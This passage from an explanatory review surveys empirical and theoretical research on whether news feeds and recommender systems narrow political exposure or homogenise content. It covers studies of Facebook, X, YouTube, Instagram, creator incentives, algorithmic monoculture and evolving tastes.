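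Yet people also read proportionally more articles from the other side through search and social networks than through direct visits. Flaxman and colleagues classed the most liberal third of the outlets as left-leaning and the most conservative third as right-leaning, then calculated the share of each reader's partisan articles that came from the side he or she read less. This share was below 20% for every route.

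The average political positions of two people's news can move further apart even as each person reads a wider range of outlets. Suppose one person reads only a site with a conservative share of 0.40, and another reads only a site at 0.50, both by going there directly. They are 0.10 apart. Through a social network, the first reads two articles from outlets at 0.25 and one from an outlet at 0.55, for an average of 0.35. The second reads two from outlets at 0.65 and one from an outlet at 0.35, for an average of 0.55. They are now 0.20 apart, although each gets a third of their articles from across the political middle. In the terms used for topics, overlap between readers has fallen and within-reader diversity has risen.

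People's own habits produced the narrowest reading. About 78% of the readers got most of their news from a single publication, and 94% got most of it from at most two. Opponents of the filter-bubble idea can fairly point to this, since algorithms did not choose those publications. But reading varied sources does not guarantee exposure to opposing views. The 2% of readers furthest to the right read a very wide range of outlets, yet only 3% of their partisan articles came from left-leaning ones. They moved between centrist sites and a variety of conservative ones.

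Google News is the route in this study that most resembles a recommender, since it personalised its selection and its engineers had worked with collaborative filtering. It had the lowest distance between readers, and individual readers' articles were relatively varied. This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence comes from 0.4% of the traffic, and people who chose to use a news aggregator in 2013 may already have had broader tastes.

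Self-selection affects the other routes too. Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether social networks divided readers politically through their ranking, through friends with similar politics or through people's choice of what to click. A person who searches for "obamacare" instead of "health care reform" has already tilted the results. The data are also old and exclude phones. In 2013 only about one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news article, so the figures describe a period when social networks mattered much less for news.

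### The same person on different days

*How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* (Scharkow, Mangold and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses the self-selection problem by comparing people with themselves. The study used browser records from 2,970 Germans in November 2012 and 2,035 in December 2018 to count each person's daily visits to 319 news sites, ignoring visits shorter than ten seconds.

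Their statistical model separates a person's usual habits from departures from them. Leaving out its random terms and its conversion to logarithms, it has the form

$$y_{it} = \mu + \beta_W\,(x_{it}-\bar x_i) + \beta_B\,\bar x_i$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of news outlets person $i$ visits on day $t$, $x_{it}$ is how often they use a service such as Facebook that day, and $\bar x_i$ is their average daily use. Suppose Jonas opens Facebook twice a day and reads one outlet, while Mia opens it ten times and reads four. The difference between them contributes to $\beta_B$, and could mean that Mia is more curious about everything. If Jonas opens Facebook four times one day and reads two outlets, that change contributes to $\beta_W$, and Mia's curiosity can't explain it.

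People tended to read more news, from more outlets, when they used Facebook, Twitter, Google or web portals such as Yahoo more than they usually did. Someone who visited Twitter twice as often as usual in 2012 would be expected to read about 41% more news, from about 28% more outlets. The effect of social networks was smaller in 2018. Google had the largest and most consistent effect. According to a notice from GESIS, a German social science institute, a follow-up study of six countries also found that daily use of such services went with more news and more varied sources.

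This is better evidence than a comparison of Facebook users with everyone else, but the same person's days also differ from one another. Someone who hears at lunch that a minister has resigned may open Twitter and three newspapers that afternoon, and the news would have caused both. The model adjusts for days that were busy for everybody, but not for days when a story mattered to one person in particular. Part of the gain in outlets must also be a volume effect, like the one among iTunes users.

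Scharkow and colleagues counted outlets, not viewpoints. They argue that people who use more sources typically get more diverse news, and that German outlets' audiences do not divide strongly by party. Because the audiences overlap in this way, counting outlets cannot show whether a German reader met opposing opinions. Showing that would require data on individual articles.

### Facebook's ranking and its users' clicks

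Bakshy and colleagues, who worked for Facebook, could track articles from the friends who posted them to the people who clicked on them. Their data cover 10.1 million American users who stated a political affiliation in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They scored each of 226,000 political and other serious news articles by the average politics of the people who shared it. An article is "cross-cutting" for a user if it is mainly popular with the other political side.

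The study compares the articles people would see if they came from random users, the articles their friends shared, the articles the ranked feed displayed and the articles they clicked. Relative to articles from a person's own side, ranking made cross-cutting articles 8% less likely to appear for liberals and 5% less likely for conservatives. Once an article appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely, after adjusting for its position in the feed.

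The last two rows of the table apply these reductions in turn to the friends' share. For liberals, 24 of every 100 articles from friends are cross-cutting. Reducing the 24 by 8% leaves 22.1, or 22.5% of the new total of 98.1.

| Share of cross-cutting articles | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| After ranking (calculated) | 22.5% | 34% |
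| After clicks (calculated) | 21.5% | 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues conclude that individuals' choices limited exposure to opposing political views more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. Having like-minded friends had a much larger effect than either, cutting liberals' share of opposing content almost in half. The summary that *Science* printed with the article gives reductions of roughly 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking, which do not match the article's text.

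The study's sample is unusual. A companion note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that only 25% of active American adults on Facebook stated an identifiable ideology, and that these people were more active on the site and more likely to be men. People in the study with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting articles at every stage. The effect of friends is also not entirely separate from that of software. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the original comparison ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend suggestions.

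### Outlets or articles

Messing wrote that post about a new analysis of Facebook data from the 2020 US election, by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, which seemed to show that ranking separated liberals from conservatives. The analysis used an index that runs from 0, when both groups see exactly the same things, to 1, when they see nothing in common. The index rose after ranking when the researchers calculated it by website, but not when they calculated it by article.

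The index can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated by website or by individual article or video. If ten liberals watch a left-wing video on YouTube and ten conservatives watch a right-wing one, the index is 0 by website, because everyone visited YouTube, but 1 by video. Messing argues that the figure by article is the right one, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that website figures probably understate segregation. Messing suggests that ranking may have put links to sites with mixed audiences, such as YouTube, lower in the feed. Segregation measured by website would then rise even if individual articles reached the same mix of people as before.

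Messing has a reason to defend a conclusion he published, but his argument is sound, and his reading does not entirely favour Facebook. Ranking slightly increased segregation for articles that friends and pages posted and reduced it for articles in Facebook groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The criticism also applies to Flaxman and colleagues, who gave every article its outlet's score and so probably underestimated how far apart readers of the same newspaper can be.

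### Two changes to the feed in 2020

In the same election project, academics and researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed the feeds of randomly chosen consenting users. Facebook and its users have changed since, so these trials are evidence about the platform as it was then.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. People saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. According to Messing's account of the results, the ranked feed had shown a larger share of posts from both like-minded and opposing sources, and a smaller share from those in the middle. For political posts alone, however, ranking reduced the share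 from like-minded sources.

People also spent about a fifth less time on a chronological feed. A summary on Scimex, a science news service, reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed. People may therefore see less of the other side's views on a feed with a broader mix, if they spend less time on it.

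*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what all active American adults on Facebook saw. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Posts were classified by their source, so a holiday photo from a conservative friend counted as like-minded for a conservative. News made up only 6.7% of what the median user saw, so most of these posts were not political arguments.

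The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers from late September to late December 2020.

| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of posts from like-minded sources fell by 17.5 percentage points, while the share from opposing sources rose by only 7.2 points and the share from sources that leaned neither way rose by 10.3. The software could only move up posts from each person's friends, pages and groups, and few of those leaned the other way. A social feed is therefore a poor guide to what a recommender might do with a whole newspaper to choose from.

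People's behaviour partly offset the change to their feeds. Those with the altered feed responded to more opposing posts in total, because they saw more of them, but they were less likely to respond to any given one. They also became more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw. As at *Aftenposten* and Netflix, exposure changed more easily than behaviour. Eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, showed no detectable change, and the Guess trial found none on its main attitude measures either.

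### Feeds on X

Ranking plays a larger role on Twitter, now X, because its algorithmic feed also contains posts from accounts the user does not follow. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, an early experiment with automated accounts, showed that the accounts a newcomer followed first strongly influenced what they later saw and posted. Accounts that began with right-leaning sources stayed conservative in both respects, while those that began with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre.

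In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers showed people tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline and from a chronological one, and asked how each tweet made them feel about their own political side and the other. The ranked tweets left people with a better opinion of their own side and a worse one of the other. Ranking therefore selected more divisive posts than people would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Counts of "exposure to the other side" may overstate how much readers learn about opposing views, since they can include posts that quote an opponent to mock them.

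The largest recent evidence on the political mix comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, they randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They collected the contents of people's feeds with a browser extension.

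Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on current issues, but did not change which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed little. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off.

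An algorithm that favours the same side for everybody differs from Pariser's filter bubble, in which each side gets more of its own material. If it favoured conservative posts, it would widen a liberal's political range and narrow a conservative's, while making their feeds more alike. It would also reduce the diversity of sources if everyone saw fewer posts by news organisations and more by activists. The trial is strong evidence of a political tilt on one platform in 2023, so the null results from Facebook in 2020 should not be generalised to all social media. It does not isolate the effect of collaborative filtering, because a ranking formula can favour one side for many reasons besides what similar users liked.

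### YouTube without the viewer

The main difficulty in studying YouTube is separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's own taste. If someone watches ten partisan videos in a row, the recommendations may have led them to those videos or merely matched what they already preferred.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the recommender's effect from that of users' own choices. Several bots first watched the same sequence of videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same history for each. One bot then kept copying the person's choices, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as taking a video from the list of recommendations. The difference between what the first bot and the others watched is an estimate of how much the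 person's choices added to what the recommender alone would have supplied.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people, and the difference was greatest for people who watched a great deal of partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video soon became more moderate, while those on the home page changed more slowly. The recommender therefore had a moderating effect on heavy partisan viewers, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

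The bots begin with histories that real people built up while YouTube was already making suggestions to them, so any earlier influence of the recommender counts as the person's own taste, a weakness that is hard to avoid. A bot's viewing can also become less partisan without becoming more politically varied, for example if it drifts from partisan commentary to cookery videos.

Other audits had found that automated accounts that accept whatever YouTube recommends can end up with increasingly extreme videos. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to explain how this could happen even if recommendations were not the main reason people watched such videos. They simulated a recommender that used collaborative filtering and users who enjoyed some items more than others. Users who followed recommendations blindly ended up with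 niche content, but those who chose what they enjoyed from the same lists seldom did, because most of them got little enjoyment from it.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that two of the ten videos on a list are extreme, and that the typical viewer finds such videos unpleasant and picks one only 1% of the time. An account that picks at random will choose an extreme video 20% of the time, exaggerating the typical viewer's choices twentyfold. Because people rarely click on the extreme videos they are offered, collaborative filtering also tends to suggest them less over time, and in the simulation this feedback could reduce their reach. For the small minority who enjoy such videos, the system could instead learn to suggest more of them, and an average across all viewers would hardly show this.

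## Whether recommendations make the available content more alike

All the studies described so far treat the supply of articles, songs and videos as fixed and examine how a recommender divides attention among them. But people who write or record for a living notice which of their work spreads. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranked feeds train people who post to produce more of what did well. This would change the mix on offer for everyone, including users whose opinions the feed never moved, so the null results from Facebook in 2020 don't rule out harm. The essay is a commentary with no measurements, and it leaves open whether creators would grow more alike, since a feed that rewards niche work could push them apart.

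### Two groups of readers and two creators

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, worked out when creators specialise. Suppose readers care about only two things, politics and sport. An article has a score $a$ for politics and a score $b$ for sport. The proportion between the scores is the article's genre, and their overall size is its quality. The platform knows everyone's tastes and shows each reader the best match, calculated by multiplying and adding as in matrix factorisation. A creator earns 1 for every reader the platform sends and pays a one-off cost of

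$$\text{cost} = \left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling both scores doubles the cost if $\beta$ is 1 and multiplies it by 16 if $\beta$ is 4.

Suppose two creators compete for two groups of readers, one that cares only about politics and one that cares only about sport, and winning each group earns a creator 1. Both creators start with articles that suit the two groups equally, perhaps about public money for stadiums. If the articles are equally good, either creator can win both groups by making a slightly better one, so no fixed pair of articles is stable. In equilibrium, each creator varies the quality unpredictably. The most either will spend on a blended article is 2, because winning both groups earns 2.

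Now suppose one creator drops the sport and keeps the best article's politics score. The new article wins the politics group and earns 1. Its overall size is smaller than the best article's by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so its cost is lower by a factor of $2^{\beta/2}$.

| Exponent $\beta$ | Cost of the best blended article | Cost of the politics-only article | Profit from specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
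| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

With $\beta = 1$, specialising loses money and both creators keep making blended articles. With $\beta = 4$, specialising pays, so the blend can't last. The threshold is 2 because these two groups have nothing in common. For any two groups of equal size, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it is

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

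where $\cos\theta$ measures how similar the groups' tastes are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A similarity of 0.5 gives a threshold of 4, and 0.8 gives 10. Creators therefore converge when readers are alike or when it costs little extra to please everyone at once. The number of creators makes no difference to the threshold.

Above the threshold, if the number of creators is finite, they spread over infinitely many blends of politics and sports instead of dividing neatly into political and sports writers. They can also make a profit because each faces less competition, whereas competition eliminates profits when all creators work in one genre.

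In this model, personalisation makes specialising worthwhile. A single list for everyone, such as a popularity ranking, in effect serves one average reader, so competing creators all choose the same genre. But the model leaves out popularity bias, because it assumes the platform knows every reader's tastes perfectly. It also assumes that all creators have the same skills and that each makes only one item.

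### When the system experiments

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, fix the quality of every item and let the recommender vary. Their system does not always show the best match. The probability that a reader sees item $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{m_k/\tau}}$$

where $m_i$ is how well the item matches the reader and $\tau$ sets how widely the system spreads its recommendations. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the reader almost always gets the best match. A larger $\tau$ can represent exploration, in which the system tries out items of uncertain appeal to learn more about people's tastes.

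Suppose four creators compete for the same politics and sport readers. Three write blended articles, which match either group at 0.71. The fourth writes only about politics, which matches politics readers at 1 and sport readers at 0. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the fourth creator reaches 86% of politics readers and almost no sport readers, or 43% of everyone. A blended article would have reached 25%. If $\tau$ is 1, the fourth creator reaches 31% of politics readers and 14% of sport readers, or about 22% of everyone, so a blended article would reach more people.

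Hron and colleagues prove that when a system spreads its recommendations widely enough across creators, it is nearly stable for every creator to aim at the average reader. They also fitted matrix factorisation to MovieLens ratings and Last.fm play data, then simulated competition among 10 or 100 creators. With the amount of spreading set to $\tau = 1$, the creators crowded together in every version. At lower values of $\tau$, only small clusters formed.

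Some designers add exploration to give people more variety, and in the 2018 news-app trial a system of this kind led people to read more widely. But if Hron and colleagues are right, exploration could eventually discourage niche writing, because it shows niche articles to many people who don't want them and shows their natural audience something else. The effect depends on competition. With only two creators, the only possible stable outcome, if there is one, is that both aim at the average reader, however little the system explores. The researchers also assume that creators can place their work exactly where they want in the system's map of tastes, which they call perhaps their least realistic assumption.

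Platforms may also use attention to keep creators working. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform funded by advertising. The platform's best algorithm recommends some items that viewers would rather not see, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. The most skilled creators also reach viewers who prefer other categories. An individual's feed could therefore become more varied as a side effect of rewarding a few successful creators.

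### Headlines, videos and songs

There is fairly good evidence that publishers respond to algorithms. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched print and online headlines for the same articles at 11 large American newspapers between 2017 and 2024, and measured their political slant using phrases from the Congressional Record. The online headlines were more slanted and more negative. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, the slant of online headlines moved towards that of print, but the difference in emotional tone did not change.

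Comparing online headlines with print ones is stronger than comparing before and after, because a dramatic news week affects both versions. But anything else that changed only online that summer would still look like an effect of Facebook. Shen also estimates that a different algorithm would remove about 90% of the extra slant, but this figure comes from a model of how readers, newspapers and Facebook behave. The study did not measure whether the newspapers became more alike. Online headlines leaned further left than print at most papers and further right at *The Wall Street Journal*, so Facebook's influence may have made some papers less alike.

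*The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) examines 23,283 Instagram posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines from February 2022 to April 2023. Instagram began to favour video in May 2022. Likes and comments on video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of their posts that contained video by an average of 5%. The largest increase came only after late July, when Instagram had already promised to reconsider the change because of user protests. This shows at most that the outlets converged on a format, since they can cover the same events in video or in photographs. Every outlet faced the change at the same time, so the study had no unaffected publishers for comparison.

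Search rankings may encourage outlets to cover the same topics. According to *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), which covers Brazil, Britain and the United States, each additional article an outlet published on a search term was associated with a 10.4% greater chance of appearing in Google's results for it. An editor who knew this would have a reason to publish another article on a widely covered subject. The audit did not test whether editors do so, and outlets that publish a lot may rank highly for other reasons.

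In *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?*, Bourreau, Moreau and Wikström analysed weekly music charts in ten countries from 1990 to 2015. They measured how much the songs varied in ten attributes, including tempo, loudness, duration and danceability. Variety fell in the periods they associate with iTunes and YouTube, then rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. This is partial evidence against the idea that streaming makes music uniform. Charts contain only the songs that sold or streamed best, so their variety can rise while the range of all recorded music shrinks. The data also end in 2015, so they are weak evidence about recommenders in 2026.

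Content can also converge without a recommender. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) finds that the lyrics of songs entered in an Italian festival have grown more alike over the years. The festival is not a ranked feed, so a similar trend on Spotify would not by itself show that Spotify caused it.

Shared ownership is a strong rival explanation for similar coverage across news sites. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) compares the same pairs of sites when they shared an owner and when they didn't, scoring the overlap in their coverage from 0 to 1. The average pair of American sites scored 0.055, and sharing an owner added 0.325. The effect was the same size outside the United States.

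*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. About one in five had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. A recommender that sends someone to four outlets instead of two may therefore still show them the same agency report. The paper's method for finding near-copies detected none of the articles that three AI models had reworded (200 per model), so researchers who count matching text could now miss that articles are becoming more alike in what they report.

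So publishers adjust slant, format and probably topic to suit the platforms, but none of this work shows that recommenders have made content as a whole more alike. There is even less evidence on collaborative filtering in particular, because none of these platforms ranks by it alone.

### The same algorithm everywhere

Content might also converge if many services relied on similar systems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers depending on the same algorithm. They begin with the complaint that people increasingly enjoy the same songs and films, but their model is about hiring.

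Two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a more accurate algorithmic ranking from the same vendor. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. If both buy the vendor's ranking, they use the same list, so the second firm to hire gets the second person on it.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of each firm's hire, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which bigger mistakes are less likely.

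| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Both then end up slightly worse off than if it did not exist, because they have lost the benefit of a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must on average be better than the second choice on the same list. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The loss in this example is only half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there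 does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The paradox does not apply to reading, because it depends on scarcity. When a firm hires a candidate, other firms can no longer hire that person, but a million people can read the same article. If two newspapers recommend the same excellent report on pensions, neither paper's readers are worse off.

Services that use the same recommender can make the same mistakes. Suppose a recommender has a 20% chance of overlooking a good new writer. If five services use independent systems, the chance that all five overlook the writer is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same system and the same data, it is 1 in 5. The writer may then give up, and the mistake is never discovered.

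Methods do spread between real services, and the German news site took its algorithm from Google's engineers. But the site trained the algorithm on its own readers' clicks, and services with the same algorithm can recommend very different things if their readers differ. A single platform that many publishers depend on for their audience, as newspapers did with Facebook, is a closer parallel to the hiring model.

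### Tastes that change with exposure

Readers' tastes also change. The marketing researcher Samsun Knight models how in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026) and explains the model for general readers in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In the model, people need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they like it, and they tire of it if they hear it too often.

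Suppose a listener's favourite style would give them enjoyment of 6, 6, 5 and 4 over the next four months, while an unfamiliar style would give 2, 5, 8 and 9. The unfamiliar style gives more enjoyment in total, 24 against 21, but a service that tests both for one month would measure 2 against 6 and drop it. Knight calls this myopia, and it can happen even if the service has a perfect model of how tastes develop.

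The other mistake is to treat tastes as fixed. If the service plays only the favourite, it may learn to predict the listener's growing boredom very accurately, but it never plays the alternative enough to learn that the listener would come to love it. All its data therefore confirm its predictions, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. This is a form of the feedback loop from the earlier simulations, except that the recommendations change people's tastes as well as the system's data.

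Knight concludes that a less accurate recommender can leave listeners better off in the long run, because its mistakes reduce the repetition of overplayed music and expose listeners to unfamiliar music. Too many mistakes do harm, since the service then loses useful information about what people enjoy. Repetition is a worse problem in a larger catalogue, where the system can keep rotating a small familiar selection while good alternatives remain undiscovered.

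This argument is theoretical, as *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) points out. Knight did not use subscriber data, and proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human ones over time. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973. Knight suggests that an algorithm would have dropped it after a disappointing test, but also says that radio stations run by people largely avoided it for years. The example shows that new styles need time, but not whether editors would give them more of it than software would.

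Companies can also add variety on purpose. Salvador reports that a new Spotify system for podcasts increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in online tests. The tests did not measure overfamiliarity.

Knight recommends some random experimentation because it helps unfamiliar work find an audience, while Hron and colleagues warn that a lot of it removes the reward for making such work. They could both be right if a service experimented a little and kept showing a new style to the people most likely to come to like it, but neither model includes both changing tastes and competing creators.

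### What a trial's two groups have in common

Each person can read a wider variety of content even as the range available shrinks, because nobody reads more than a small part of it. Suppose a news site covers 20 topics, and people read about 3 of them without recommendations and about 5 with them. Over several years, writers abandon the 10 topics that the system seldom recommends. People with recommendations can still read about 5 of the remaining 10. If they choose topics at random, the average number that two of them have in common rises from 1.25 to 2.5.

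A randomised trial at this site would show a gain of two topics per reader in the first year and the same gain after the 10 topics had disappeared. A trial can only detect differences between its groups, and both groups choose from the same reduced catalogue because writers write for the whole readership. A longer trial would have the same problem if it still compared readers on one site.

Short trials can also miss changes in what writers produce. If only 1% of readers see a new algorithm, it hardly affects any writer's income, so writers have little reason to change what they write. Writers also need time to adapt. The French outlets on Instagram made their largest change about three months after the first announcement, and moving to another subject probably takes longer than adding video. Hron and colleagues note that platforms can't easily assign creators to separate groups, because a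 creator's audience would have to be split too.

Chan's *The impact of recommender systems on content consumption and production* describes a field experiment that partly avoids this problem. On a large video-sharing platform, the researchers stopped recommending certain very popular creators to randomly chosen users, many of whom could also post videos. This design can show how the videos people see affect the videos they make, but not how professional creators would respond if recommendations changed for the whole audience.

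Hron and colleagues suggest simulating creators' responses before a platform launches a new algorithm. This would at least flag possible problems, though the results would depend on the simulation's assumptions. A direct test would need separate markets. A company could change its recommender in some countries or languages but not others, then compare what creators in the two groups produce over several years. Creators who publish across borders would blur the comparison, and few companies would want to keep a weaker system running in half their markets for years.
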